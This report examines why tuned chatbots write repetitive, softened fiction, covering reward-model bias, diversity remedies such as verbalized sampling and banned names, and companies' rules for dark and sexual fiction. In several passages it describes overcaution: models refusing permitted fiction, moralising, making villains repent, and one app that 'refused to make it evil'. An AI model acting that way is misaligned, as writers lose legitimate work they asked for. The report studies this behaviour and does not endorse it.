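If tuning only amplified what is common in human writing, chatbots from different companies should repeat mostly the same things. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.13 million poems from 16 tuned open-weight models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects, and found some habits that the models shared and others specific to individual models.

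Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. But Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26 to 53% of theirs, while no other model used it in more than 2%. OpenAI's smaller open-weight model used "quiet" in 66% of its poems. Mistral's Ministral models opened one poem in six with "in twilight's hush".

A general taste for the familiar would promote a word like "light". "Plea" is much harder to explain that way, because raters everywhere would have to like it, yet the effect would have to appear only in Google's training. A more likely source is something particular to one company, such as its example replies or the quirks of its reward model. Zhang and colleagues print three stories that a chatbot wrote from the opening "Without a goodbye", and in all three a woman called Elara has vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. Elara is not a common name in human fiction, so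 a taste for the familiar doesn't easily explain it either.

The models rhymed a few words far more often than others, although even the model with the smallest range rhymed 3,794 different words within two lines of each other. The most common 1% of rhyming pairs made up between 31 and 50% of all the models' rhymes, compared with 12% in a collection of 1,442 human poems. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a larger collection has more rare rhymes, so its top 1% includes more pairs. The human poems were also published work, with a different mix of forms and subjects.

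Matthews and Hamilton didn't include base models in their comparison, so they can't show that tuning caused the repetition, but their results fit a process that makes rare choices rarer without eliminating them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, too, changing how users ask recovered a good part of the lost variety, which suggests that the tuned model can still produce it.

### Reward models that prefer machine-written stories

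Chatbots learn raters' tastes through a reward model, which may add its own biases. As noted earlier, *StoryAlign* found that reward models undervalue human stories. It tested the models on 1,133 sets of four stories. A panel of language models picked the best story in each set, and people checked its choices. Where the panel disagreed strongly, people ranked the stories themselves.

Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Several purpose-built reward models did worse, and the lowest scored 14.9%. With so many sets, bad luck can't explain such a score, so the model must have consistently rewarded something other than what the judges valued. GPT-4o, the best existing judge, was right 66.3% of the time. Reward models generally did best when the winning story stood out for fluency, and worse when it stood out for creativity or characterisation. A chapter whose whole effect depends on the father's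 character would be at a disadvantage.

If a company tunes a chatbot with such a reward model, its stories should drift towards the machine-written fiction that the reward model already favours. If some of those stories later become training examples, the drift could grow. This could also explain how an odd habit like naming characters Elara spreads without any rater liking it. However, the researchers didn't test this by tuning a chatbot with a biased reward model. They also had no category for hopeful or moral endings, so their results explain sameness better than softening.

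The fault can be reduced. The researchers trained their own reward model on about 100,000 pairs of stories, many of them based on human writing, and it was right 75% of the time. It had only 8 billion parameters, so the other models' weakness is at least partly due to their data rather than their size.

### Harm ratings, the assistant's manner and missing text

Familiarity and biased reward models can explain why stories are alike, but the father's remorse may need a cause more directly concerned with content.

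Companies also collect judgements about which of two replies is less harmful. Song describes a method in which a language model produces these judgements without a human rater, by critiquing and revising replies according to written principles. The raters' judgements or the principles may be aimed at dangerous advice, but a reward model learns from the text. A father in a novel who explains that beating his son is good for him uses the same sentences as a man defending himself in an advice column. If the reward model marks down both, it penalises the fiction, which nobody intended.

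This would produce the pattern in the last row of the earlier table, with fewer bleak endings but no particular tendency towards hopeful ones. Jun and colleagues measured a drop in faithfulness to villains, which is consistent with this explanation. Li and colleagues' results are not, because most of the moralising they found was in sessions on harmless topics.

The assistant's manner may explain that better. Tuning teaches a model to answer every request in one considerate, helpful voice, and that voice may carry over to characters who shouldn't have it. This would also fit the low scores for selfish characters in Yi and colleagues' test. But the explanation could fit nearly any softening. A more specific version would predict that a father softens more when he narrates his own chapter than when someone else describes him, because the narrator's voice is closer to the assistant's. A tester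 could check this with pairs of requests that differ only in the narrator.

Part of the cause may come before tuning. If a company removes violent or sexual text from the base model's training data, the reference probability of a dark ending will already be low, and tuning scales that probability up or down. Suppose such filtering cuts bleak endings from 20% to 5%, and the others grow in proportion. A taste for familiarity with an exponent of 3 would then leave about one bleak ending in 2,000, even though filtering and tuning would each look fairly harmless alone.

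Training data can also lack certain text even when no filter removed it. Ippolito and colleagues suspected this was why Wordcraft handled lesbian romances badly. Testing the base model can reveal this kind of cause. If the base model already avoids the ending, changing the ratings won't fully restore that ending. The direct experiment would be to train two models from scratch, one with the dark fiction and one without, but that would cost far more.

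### Would a model that stopped refusing still soften?

A company can probably reduce refusals without reducing softening, because declining a request and writing a milder story are different replies, and making one less likely doesn't determine what replaces it. Suppose a model refuses to write the father's chapter in 40 of 100 attempts, writes a repentant father in 45, and follows the request in 15. If the company removes the refusals and the other two replies keep their relative frequencies, the model would write 75 repentant fathers and 25 unrepentant ones. The novelist gets what she asked for more often, but she also gets 30 more softened chapters.

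Published comparisons support the same conclusion, though none isolates the question perfectly. Matthews and Hamilton left out of their similarity scores every prompt that any model had clearly refused. The remaining poems were still more alike than randomly paired ones, so sameness doesn't depend on refusal. Li and colleagues found morals and toned-down language in stories the model had agreed to write. In Yi and colleagues' villain test, grok-4 did no better than claude-sonnet-4.5, despite xAI's promise of fewer restrictions.

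Zhang and colleagues report that their method for restoring variety didn't weaken the models' safety behaviour, which suggests that a company can also reduce sameness while keeping refusals. But a model with more varied output may still not follow a dark request faithfully, so the finding is better evidence about sameness, such as the ticking clock, than about softening, such as the father's remorse.

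Refusal and softening can still share a cause. If a reward model penalises any text that sounds like approval of violence, the chatbot becomes less likely to write the unrepentant father and more likely to refuse or write a repentant one. Retraining it without that penalty on fiction should reduce both refusals and softening. Suppressing refusals after training, or relaxing a filter outside the model, would not remove the penalty's effect on the story.

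The cleanest test would be to give the same premises, with an explicit request for a bleak ending, to an open-weight model and a version of it altered only to refuse less, then compare the stories for the premises both accepted. If the altered version followed the request no more often, the alteration would have made the model accept more premises without changing the stories it writes.

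## Changing training and prompting to get less uniform fiction

Only a developer can retrain a model, but users can change their requests, and other companies can build software around a model without access to its weights. Most tests of these remedies measure whether stories differ from one another, which is only part of what the novelist wants. A model could write a hundred chapters about the abusive father that differ in other ways but all have him repent.

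### Saying what the story needs

The simplest remedy is to state the tone and the ending in the prompt. If the novelist specifies that the father stays proud of himself and that dinner ends in silence, she replaces two defaults with instructions. The villain tests suggest that a model may follow such instructions imperfectly, but they still give it more guidance than a prompt that leaves the tone and ending open.

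Requiring specific content in a story can reduce uniformity more than a general instruction to avoid clichés, though the effect is modest. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) told 20 models to avoid clichéd character names. Thirteen of them repeated names more than before, but the average change was small enough to be chance. When the prompt gave no subject for the story, the instruction barely affected how alike the stories were. Their average similarity was 0.309 with it and 0.312 without it, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Requiring five particular things to appear in each story lowered the figure to 0.271.

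### Asking for several stories and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose a method called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for five stories in a single reply, each with the model's estimate of its probability. The user can also ask only for unlikely stories, such as those with a probability below 10%.

The idea follows from their account of mode collapse, in which a collapsed model tends to give the most typical reply to any request. Asked for one story, it gives a stock story, but asked for a range of stories, it gives a plausible range. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the simpler task of naming US states. With ordinary requests, models kept answering California or Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, its figures were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

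For fiction, each model wrote 30 continuations per method for each of 100 openings from books. The variety score was 100% minus the average similarity in meaning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded the quality.

| Model | Variety: separate requests | Variety: list of five | Variety: five with probabilities | Quality: separate requests | Quality: five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 27.8 | 29.2 | 59.7 | 54.5 |
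| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23.0 | 26.4 | 32.4 | 62.2 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4 | 29.6 | 34.6 | 65.8 | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.8 | 41.8 | 49.0 | 63.0 | 58.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 25.6 | 30.4 | 36.2 | 70.7 | 71.5 |

Verbalized sampling made every model's stories more varied, but three of the five models lost three to five points of quality. A version that spreads the request over several turns avoided most of this loss. With it, GPT-4.1 scored 30.8 for variety and 58.9 for quality. The true loss could be smaller, because a model graded the stories and may mark them down for being unusual.

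Zhang and colleagues also report that more capable models gain more variety, but their story results don't show this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained no more variety than their smaller versions, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the larger models lost less quality.

Much of the gain in variety measured by software comes from asking for several stories at once. Averaged over eight models, asking for a plain list of five raised variety by 7.5 points, and asking for a list with probabilities (verbalized sampling) raised it by 12.5. But human readers saw a difference only when the request included probabilities. On a four-point scale of dissimilarity, they gave 2.74 to stories from separate requests, 2.76 to stories from plain lists and 3.06 to stories from verbalized sampling. The paper's headline gain of 25.7% in human ratings matches its result for poems, while the gain for stories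 is about 12%.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions with many right answers and found that verbalized sampling had little advantage over a plain request for every answer. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 93% of the possibilities and verbalized sampling covered 87%. A small Llama model did slightly better with verbalized sampling (94%) than with the plain request (92%). Short answers are a poor proxy for stories, but a user loses little by trying the plain request first.

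*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues that adjustments during use can't close the gap, because the narrowing comes from the training data. Zhang and colleagues' results for poems from Tulu 3 fit a milder claim, that such adjustments close only part of it. After preference tuning, verbalized sampling raised the poems' variety from 10.8% to about 30%, recovering a little over half of what tuning had removed. The usual alternative is to raise the temperature, which makes the model choose unlikely words more often, but according to *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* this adds more incoherence than novelty.

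Stories with different plots can still share prose habits. For the opening "Without a goodbye", verbalized sampling replaced the three stories about a vanished Elara with stories about a friend's email, the death of the last star and a DJ who collapses behind his turntables. Yet all three new stories dwell on what did not happen. The email contains no good wishes, the star doesn't explode, and the music doesn't fade. Mozo Quesada and colleagues list a similar construction, denying one thing to assert another, among the formulas chatbots overuse.

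### Banning a name and getting another

Character names are a good test of whether a remedy removes a habit or only moves it, because software can count them. Mozo Quesada and colleagues collected 44,782 stories from their 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. Their measure is the chance that two characters, picked at random from one model's stories, have the same name. If name i belongs to cᵢ of N characters, the chance is

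Σ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

For example, if four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six all have different names, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is 12/90, or about 13%.

The researchers then split this figure into the part that comes from a model's old favourites, the names given to at least 2% of the characters in its ordinary stories, and the part that comes from all other names. If a remedy lowers the first part and raises the second, the model is repeating new names in place of the old ones.

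In one remedy, each model was given a list of its 20 most common names and told not to use them. In another, a second model reviewed each story and triggered a revision if a name had appeared too often. The researchers' own method, speculative naming, uses a running count to help choose names.

| Method | Repetition of old favourites | Repetition of other names | Real first names, English stories |
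|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.0% | about 0.3% | 52% |
| Ban on 20 names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Reviewing model | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Speculative naming, strict version | 0% | 0.4% | 44% |

Under the ban, Google's Gemma 3 named 44 characters Hemlock. Llama 3.3 had rarely named its characters, but when given a list of forbidden names it produced 78 characters called Zorvath and 73 called Zephyrine. The researchers also tested a version of Gemma that others had trained to avoid overused phrases. The suppressed names stayed rare, but other names became more common. When the researchers gave this model a ban list as well, its most common name became Fitzwilliam, with 51 characters.

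Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that lists of banned names displace repetition rather than remove it. Their figures support a weaker claim, because total repetition fell from 7.3% to 1.6%, and new favourites replaced only about a sixth of the repetition the ban had eliminated. A more serious problem is that the share of characters with a name found in official records fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German (last column), so the models often avoided Elara by inventing stranger names.

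In speculative naming, the model writes the story with placeholders for names, then suggests five sets of names with a probability for each, as in verbalized sampling. A program multiplies each set's probability by exp(−λ · f), where f is how common its names already are and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose Elara has a probability of 0.5 and belongs to 12% of earlier characters, while Ruth has a probability of 0.2 and belongs to 1%. With λ at 10, their weights are about 0.15 and 0.18, so Ruth becomes slightly more likely than Elara. The strict version rejects any name that already belongs to at least 2% of earlier characters.

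Placeholders and verbalized sampling cut repetition by 89% even without a penalty. The strict version cut it by 95% but used 3.3 times as many tokens. The researchers acknowledge that its own rule guarantees its score of zero for old favourites. The low figure for other names is better evidence, because it means the running count caught new favourites as they emerged. Without the running count, one model kept naming 9 to 12% of its characters Elara throughout a run of 209 stories.

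Readers showed no clear preference for the result. Three people, one of them the paper's first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method produced each. They preferred the names from the strict version in six of eight decided comparisons with ordinary stories, but found the ordinary story more creative in seven of ten. Either result could easily be due to chance. Someone who reads only two stories also can't see that a name recurs in hundreds of others, so this remedy mostly benefits people who read a lot of one model's fiction.

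### What writers wanted from Fabula

Google DeepMind's writing app Fabula also uses a model without retraining it. The app plans a story in scenes and smaller units called beats before writing the script (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, *Fabula*, 2026). To avoid clichés, it first has the model list well-known stories to stay away from.

The team consulted 42 experts, mostly from theatre, film and television. Eighteen gave interviews and 25 took part in writing sessions, including one who did both. They praised how the app handled structure, and one said it could break an idea into "a perfectly workable scene". They were less impressed by the prose, which some called "generic" or "corny". One compared using the app to working with somebody "much more commercially minded". That may suit a writer who needs a conventional draft.

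Several experts wanted a tool that would surprise them. Two asked for an "absurdity dial" or more non sequiturs, and another wanted help avoiding the predictable version of a story. They also wanted finer control, because adding one character could disrupt the rest of the plot and a small revision could make the app rewrite the whole structure. In response, the team added controls for locking parts of a story and for adding or deleting single elements. It also added a chat window that comments on a writer's own script, because many of the writers wanted help with their work more than finished text. Mirowski and colleagues found most of the experts through personal contacts, so these requests don't show what chatbot users in general want.

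The wish for surprise conflicts with how the team measured quality. The team had a model score stories against 63 guidelines, many of them from books on storytelling. The scores agreed fairly well with human preferences (a correlation of 0.83 after improvements). But under one guideline, the main character should change significantly, and under another, the ending should greatly reduce the audience's uncertainty. The father's chapter would lose points on the first, and perhaps on both, because it was written the way the novelist asked. Mirowski and colleagues recognise the related risk that a rater designed to reduce inconsistency may also filter out the absurdities that experienced writers find useful.

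The sessions also showed that a chatbot can change a character's name without changing anything else in the story. One writer asked for a Muslim character and got only "a generic Muslim name". Variety measured by counting names would still increase.

### Rewarding unusual answers in training

Developers can try to correct the preference data or the way training uses it, and Song describes several such methods from 2025. Diverse Preference Optimization filters the training replies to keep rare but good ones. Chung and colleagues change the training objective to give more weight to unique answers. Creative Preference Optimization rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

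The formula from the previous section helps to explain what such a reward could achieve. Suppose training adds a bonus of −δ · log π_ref(y | x), which grows as a reply becomes less probable under the reference model. The exponent on familiarity then changes from 1 + α/β to

1 + (α − δ)/β

When α/β is 2, setting δ to half of α lowers the exponent from 3 to 2. The share of hopeful endings to the father's chapter then falls from 78% to about 66%, and the share of bleak ones rises from 5% to about 11%. Setting δ equal to α lowers the exponent to 1, which restores the proportions from before tuning.

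A larger bonus is risky. When δ reaches α + β, the exponent is zero and the reference model's probabilities no longer affect the result. Only the merit score then separates an original chapter from nonsense, since both are improbable. Above that point, training favours text simply for being improbable. The published methods may not use this exact bonus, but any reward for rarity depends on a reliable measure of quality, and *StoryAlign* found that many reward models judge stories poorly.

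*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents a different approach, MoDA, which uses reinforcement learning to tie varied answers to explicit markers for different modes. The paper also criticises earlier evaluations for testing diversity or quality in isolation. When fiction is tested only for diversity, a model can score well by writing some very bad stories.

A developer may sometimes be able to trace a habit to particular documents. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), cited in *Narrative Flattening* (2026), traced recurring names, settings and professions to preference data rather than to the much larger collection used to train the base model. Mozo Quesada and colleagues report that a recurring character called Elias, in stories about a lighthouse, led back to 3,053 stories in one open model's tuning data. Removing a few thousand stories is a far smaller job than correcting every rater's taste, but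 the experience with banned names suggests checking what replaces Elias.

### Tuning on an author's books

Another option is to change the examples used to tune the models. Mirowski and colleagues report a 2025 experiment in which Chakrabarty and colleagues tuned leading models on the works of specific writers. In blind tests, judges with master's-level training in creative writing found that the models could produce short prose in those writers' styles.

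Asking for a style appears to be much less reliable. Writers using Fabula tried and failed to get scripts in the style of Bertolt Brecht and David Cronenberg. An attempt at Samuel Beckett had some success, but one at Harold Pinter produced nothing. These were informal attempts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they aren't a fair comparison with the tuned models, but they suggest why a developer might tune a model even though users can simply name an author.

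Tuning a model on one novelist's books replaces one style with another, and Skobelev and colleagues' results imply that every user may get that novelist's habits. If the books contain unrepentant fathers, the model may become better at writing them, which would reduce softening as well as stock prose. Otherwise, the prose may improve while the father still repents. Mirowski and colleagues also cite research in which writers regard style imitation as a contrived task because they want to find their own voice. Rules about imitating authors could also limit what a company may offer.

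### Amplifying selected weights

In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) alter a model's weights without further training. They run the model on contrasting prompts, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise". They score each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals that reach it, and add up the scores across each set of prompts. They then enlarge, by the same proportion, all the weights that rank near the top for the creative prompts but not for the others.

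The researchers tested six open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to name ten words as unrelated to one another as possible. The altered models reached the 94th percentile of human scores on average, compared with the 88th for models that were only prompted to be creative. The researchers picked the best settings for each model on this same task, which probably makes the result look better than it is.

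Their other tests are more convincing because they used those settings on new tasks. They asked 720 people to rate either unusual uses for everyday objects or ideas for game-show challenges, without telling them which came from an altered model. Originality ratings rose by 0.36 standard deviations for the uses and 0.40 for the challenges, but the uses also became less practical. For example, one altered model suggested hollowing out a book to make a giant marimba, which raters found original and surprising but not very useful.

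Repetition fell much less in longer answers. In the word task, each model's ten most common words made up about 25% of its output before the change and 15% after it. For the game-show challenges, which were a paragraph long, the average similarity among answers from the same model fell by only 5.5%.

The alteration also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by 3.1 percentage points. When Schapiro and colleagues tried to spare the weights that mattered for those questions, accuracy fell by another 0.7 points. They take this as evidence that the same weights support both originality and factual reasoning. A novelist might not mind if a chatbot knew less chemistry, but would mind if it lost track of which characters were in a scene. None of the tests used stories, so it isn't clear whether the alteration would make fiction more original or just less coherent.

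### Variety without darkness

A model that always ended the father's chapter with a tearful embrace could vary the plot by sometimes having him write a letter of apology or visit his son in hospital, but he would still be sorry in every version.

The same thing can happen when the change does produce some bleak endings. Suppose that tuning combined a taste for familiarity (α/β = 2) with the penalty for bleak endings from the previous section. A model that started with 50% hopeful, 30% ambiguous and 20% bleak endings would then write about 81%, 17% and 2%. If the developer removed the taste for familiarity but kept the penalty, the shares would be 57, 34 and 8%. The chance that two chapters end the same way would drop from 68% to 45%, a large gain in variety, but bleak endings would still be less than half as common as before tuning.

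None of the tests of remedies described here measured both things. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety and quality of the stories but not how dark they were. Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured the repetition and naturalness of names, and readers' preferences. Schapiro and colleagues measured originality, usefulness and repetition. *Narrative Flattening* comes closer because it examines how tuning compresses emotional range and theme as well as style, but it doesn't address how to restore them.

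Fabula reports that one writer tried to make a mother evil, but its app "refused to make it evil". Another wanted an older Central Asian woman to be sassy, but the app kept making her bland. The app already had detailed character plans and a step for avoiding familiar stories, but these didn't produce the characters the writers wanted. Two reports can't show how often this happens, and the writers' instructions may have been unclear. But they describe a failure of steerability that a measure of variety would miss.

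Verbalized sampling might still help the novelist. If a model can write the unrepentant father but rarely does, asking for five unlikely versions gives her more chances to get one. But if training has made that father very unlikely under any prompt, he may repent in all five versions, just in different ways.

A specific instruction could cause the same displacement seen with names. If the novelist forbids an apology, the model might have the father weep, or bring in a neighbour to condemn him. A tester who counted only apologies would record a success. Readers would have to look for any sign of remorse or outside disapproval that the novelist had ruled out. The tester could then measure variety only among the chapters that passed, so that a model couldn't score well by softening the father in new ways.

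## Writing the rules for dark and sexual fiction

A developer whose model can write varied and faithful dark fiction still has to decide which kinds its product should write. The abusive father's chapter is an easy case because it contains no sex or extreme gore. Seven other requests are more useful for comparing companies' rules: a torture scene, a racist narrator, explicit sex between adults, sexual violence, sexual content involving minors, a story about a real person, and a story containing usable technical instructions. OpenAI has revised its rules for some of these several times since 2024.

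### From the office to the novel

In the first draft of its Model Spec, dated 8 May 2024, OpenAI told its models not to serve content that would be inappropriate in a professional setting, such as erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists this among the rules, which neither developers nor users could override. The model was supposed to help with creative work only in contexts that "would be considered safe for work".

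Many novels in an ordinary bookshop would fail that test. The draft also had no separate rule on sexual content involving minors, so the same rule covered a sex scene between two married adults and one involving a child.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec divided content into three categories, which thezvi summarises in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Prohibited content covered only sexual material involving minors. Restricted content included hazardous information and sensitive personal data. Sensitive content included erotica and gore, which the model could write in some contexts. Wilkins, in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*, calls this a noteworthy change from a ban on all sexual content. OpenAI presented the revision as a commitment to letting people create "without arbitrary restrictions". The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode* reported plans to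 allow some adult content in appropriate contexts.

By October 2025, OpenAI had a rule that its models should not generate "erotica, depictions of illegal or non-consensual sexual activities, or extreme gore". The rule made an exception for scientific, historical, news, artistic and other contexts where such content was appropriate.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the Spec gained a new top level of authority in September 2025. This level, called Root, is for rules that nothing in a conversation can override. OpenAI can change rules at the next level down, System, by sending the model a message, but developers and users can't. OpenAI put the rule on erotica and gore at the System level, so a company that builds an erotica app on its models can't relax the rule. OpenAI could relax it for adults, as its postponed adult mode would require, without rewriting it.

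OpenAI updated the Spec again in December 2025 and August 2026. Its notes on those updates are mainly about teenagers and list no change to the rule on erotica and gore, though they also mention smaller edits.

The usage policies are separate rules for customers rather than models. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October 2025, forbid using its services for "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content", and *Usage Policies* still had that wording in June 2026. *We’re updating our Usage Policies* announces a revision effective 20 November 2026. The listed changes include clearer protections for children and teenagers but don't mention fiction for adults.

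### Seven requests

The table applies the October 2025 Spec to the seven requests.

| Request | OpenAI's rule | Exception for art or fiction | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture scene | No extreme gore | Yes, where appropriate | System |
| Racist narrator | No slurs or language that demeans a protected group | None named | Root |
| Explicit sex between adults | No erotica | Yes, where appropriate | System |
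| Sexual violence between adults | No depictions of non-consensual sex | Yes, where appropriate | System |
| Sexual content involving minors | Never | None | Root |
| Real person | No private information; no gratuitous abuse unless the user asks for it | None named | Root for privacy, User for abuse |
| Usable technical instructions | No detailed, actionable steps for harmful or illicit acts | None | Root |

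The torture scene is the simplest case. The rule covers only extreme gore, and a serious novel is an artistic context. OpenAI also tells its models to refuse only when its rules require it, so the model should write most torture scenes.

The rule on explicit sex is harder to apply because OpenAI doesn't define an artistic context. Asking for a story is evidently not enough, since the reply that OpenAI marks as compliant for the steamy story about two people on a train leaves out the explicit detail. A chapter of a literary novel might qualify, but careful readers of the rule could disagree, and so could raters who use it to train a model.

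For sexual violence, the writer also has to reconcile the Spec with the usage policies. The Spec would allow a rape scene in a suitable artistic context. The usage policies forbid using the service for sexual violence, which could mean only acts such as planning an assault or also include writing about one. The first reading seems better because the surrounding items, such as threats and weapons development, concern harm to real people. A company that wants its raters and customers to reach the same answer should say whether the ban applies to fiction.

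The racist narrator is the most surprising case. OpenAI allows hateful language from an objective point of view, in critical, analytical or educational contexts, as long as the text doesn't endorse it. Unlike the rule on gore, this rule doesn't mention art. A racist who narrates his own story is not objective, and a novelist may want nobody in the book to correct him. Read literally, the rules would give a model more freedom to describe torture than to let the torturer use a slur.

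OpenAI probably doesn't intend that result, since an author can portray a bigot without endorsing him. But the rule could lead a model to add a disapproving neighbour or a late change of heart, because either would supply the critical context. The writer would then get a softened story because of a published rule rather than a rater's taste.

Another instruction could affect how stories end. When a request is ambiguous, OpenAI wants the model to assume that the user has a weak preference for kindness, truth and human flourishing. This assumption concerns users' goals rather than their characters' fates, but a model could learn from it to write a kind ending when the user hasn't specified one. The assumption must never override what the user has asked for, so it doesn't justify making the abusive father repent after the novelist has ruled that out.

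The ban on sexual content involving minors has no artistic exception. When a user asks for a story about a high-school freshman having sex with a teacher, the model should decline and may offer a story about the psychological and legal consequences, without sexual detail. Survivors can still describe abuse in non-graphic terms, and the model can help a novelist write about a child's abuse as long as the text doesn't depict it.

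The rule is different for text that the user supplies. A writer can paste in her own explicit scene between adults and have the model translate it or correct its grammar, as long as it adds no new explicit material. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has a text gains little ability to do harm from a translated or corrected copy. This exception doesn't cover sexual content involving minors either.

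Usable technical instructions also remain forbidden in fiction. A character may cook methamphetamine in a filthy trailer, afraid of the fumes and of her partner, but the model must leave out precise quantities, temperatures and durations, which few readers would miss.

OpenAI has no general rule against fiction about real people. A satire in which a senator gets lost in his own office would be acceptable, but publishing his private phone number would not. OpenAI describes sexual deepfakes as a hard line. Its usage policies also forbid defamation and harassment, and whether a story counts as either depends partly on what the user does with it.

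### How other companies draw the lines

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists refusing to engage with fiction among the familiar failures of an overcautious model, along with needless caveats and unrequested moralising. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh the value of a realistic portrayal of a crime against the chance that somebody will use the details. It prohibits a few things absolutely, including material that sexualises children.

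This approach suits the racist narrator, because Claude can consider his purpose in the book. It also makes an over-refusal harder to prove. If Claude declines, a critic has to show that it weighed the considerations badly, whereas an OpenAI model that refuses an ordinary torture scene has broken a fairly specific rule. Anthropic is less flexible about explicit sex. Its September 2025 usage policy bars customers from generating sexually explicit content, so refusing to write such a scene is not an over-refusal by Anthropic's standard.

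Google's December 2024 policy on prohibited uses of generative AI forbids sexually explicit content made for pornography or sexual gratification, but allows for exceptions on artistic grounds. This resembles OpenAI's position and likewise does not settle what counts as art. xAI's January 2025 acceptable use policy is looser. It prohibits pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children, but has no general ban on explicit fiction about invented adults.

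Meta's 2024 policy for its open-weight Llama 3.1 models also has no general ban on erotica or gore, though it prohibits the sexual exploitation of children and help with weapons. People can run these models without Meta's system prompts or filters, so compliance with the policy depends on the models' training and on users' willingness to obey the licence.

### The reasons for the lines

The best reason to restrict technical instructions in fiction is that readers could use them to cause harm outside the story. That reason gives little support for restricting a torture scene, because a description of suffering doesn't give the reader a new ability to cause it.

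Sexual content involving minors is a special case because an exception for stories would allow much of what the rule against it is meant to stop. AI Dungeon's players showed in 2021 that requests for this content were commonly made through fiction, and in 2023 Vice reported that a chatbot running on GPT-3.5 had produced sexual descriptions involving children. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation and abuse* forbids sexualising anyone under 18.

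The penalties for breaking this rule have increased. Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes* reproduces an OpenAI announcement of 16 November 2026 about people who try to find abusive material through ChatGPT. They will see a warning, lose the flagged conversation and be locked out for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. These penalties are easy to defend when the system is right, but a novelist whose non-graphic chapter about abuse triggered the warning by mistake would lose a day's access and possibly her draft. OpenAI therefore needs a more accurate classifier here than for an ordinary refusal.

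Some of the other limits exist because of users' ages. Under its December 2025 principles, OpenAI wants its models to refuse sexualised or violent immersive role play with users aged 13 to 17. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) describes a version of these rules for outside developers, with separate policies on graphic violence, graphic sexual content, and romantic or violent role play. Age is a good reason to restrict erotica for teenagers but a weak one to restrict it for adults, unless the company can't tell the two groups apart.

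OpenAI openly made "reflect well on OpenAI" one of the three objectives in the first Spec, and in the December 2025 version it still lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals. This probably explains the 2024 workplace standard better than any theory of harm to people does. A company, like a bookshop, may reasonably decline to sell erotica. But if reputation is the reason, the company should say so, because a writer who is told that her scene is unsafe will look for a danger that may not exist.

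Businesses that build on a model may want different amounts of violence, from none in a homework app to plenty in crime novels. OpenAI gives developers broad latitude to add restrictions, trusting that those who restrict their users too much will lose customers. This reasoning holds only if users can tell who added the restriction. Developers can tighten the rule on erotica but can't loosen it, while a crime publisher can generate torture scenes because OpenAI already allows them.

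### Which laws reach text

Most recent legal attention to AI and sexual material concerns images, and some of the strictest laws don't cover prose. The main US federal statutes on child sexual abuse material apply to visual depictions. A separate provision covers drawings and cartoons, but it also requires a visual depiction.

In *Kaplan v. California* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that a book without pictures could be obscene. Under the test from *Miller v. California*, decided the same day, a work is obscene only if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value when taken as a whole. A serious novel with explicit scenes therefore has strong protection. In a 2011 case about video games, the Court confirmed that violence alone doesn't make a work obscene. The father's chapter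 and the torture scene are therefore outside obscenity law.

Canada goes further on minors. Its criminal code covers some written material about sexual activity with people under 18, including fiction. Prosecutors charged the Quebec horror novelist Yvan Godbout over a passage that presented a father's sexual abuse of his daughter as horrific, and a court acquitted him in 2020. In England and Wales, the Obscene Publications Act 1959 also applies to text, but it allows a defence for publications that serve literature or another public good.

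Labelling a story as fiction doesn't always prevent a defamation claim if readers can recognise a real person in it and would take a damaging statement about them as fact.

So the law supports an absolute rule on minors more strongly in some countries than in others, and gives little reason to refuse violence or ordinary sex between adults. A company that serves many countries may apply the strictest law everywhere because that is simpler, or it may follow each country's law separately. If a local law requires the model to omit something that OpenAI's Spec would allow, the October 2025 version requires the model to tell the user what kind of information is missing and why, so a writer would know that a legal requirement had changed her chapter.

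### A limit on style

In July 2026 writers noticed a new restriction unrelated to dark material. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author*, reports that ChatGPT now declines to imitate living authors closely. When Ars Technica asked for an opening scene in the style of Stephen King, ChatGPT offered an original piece with "small-town dread" instead. Keverenge asked for the opening of the *Odyssey* as King might write it and got conversational narration and psychological tension, but no close imitation. ChatGPT accepted requests to imitate Shakespeare and Christopher Marlowe.

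Keverenge also cites an audit by No Latency that compared several chatbots. ChatGPT blocked requests to imitate living authors such as King and Amy Tan but did imitate Charles Dickens and Ernest Hemingway. Google's Gemini imitated any named author. Claude and Microsoft's Copilot did so with disclaimers or warnings, and Perplexity refused even for dead authors.

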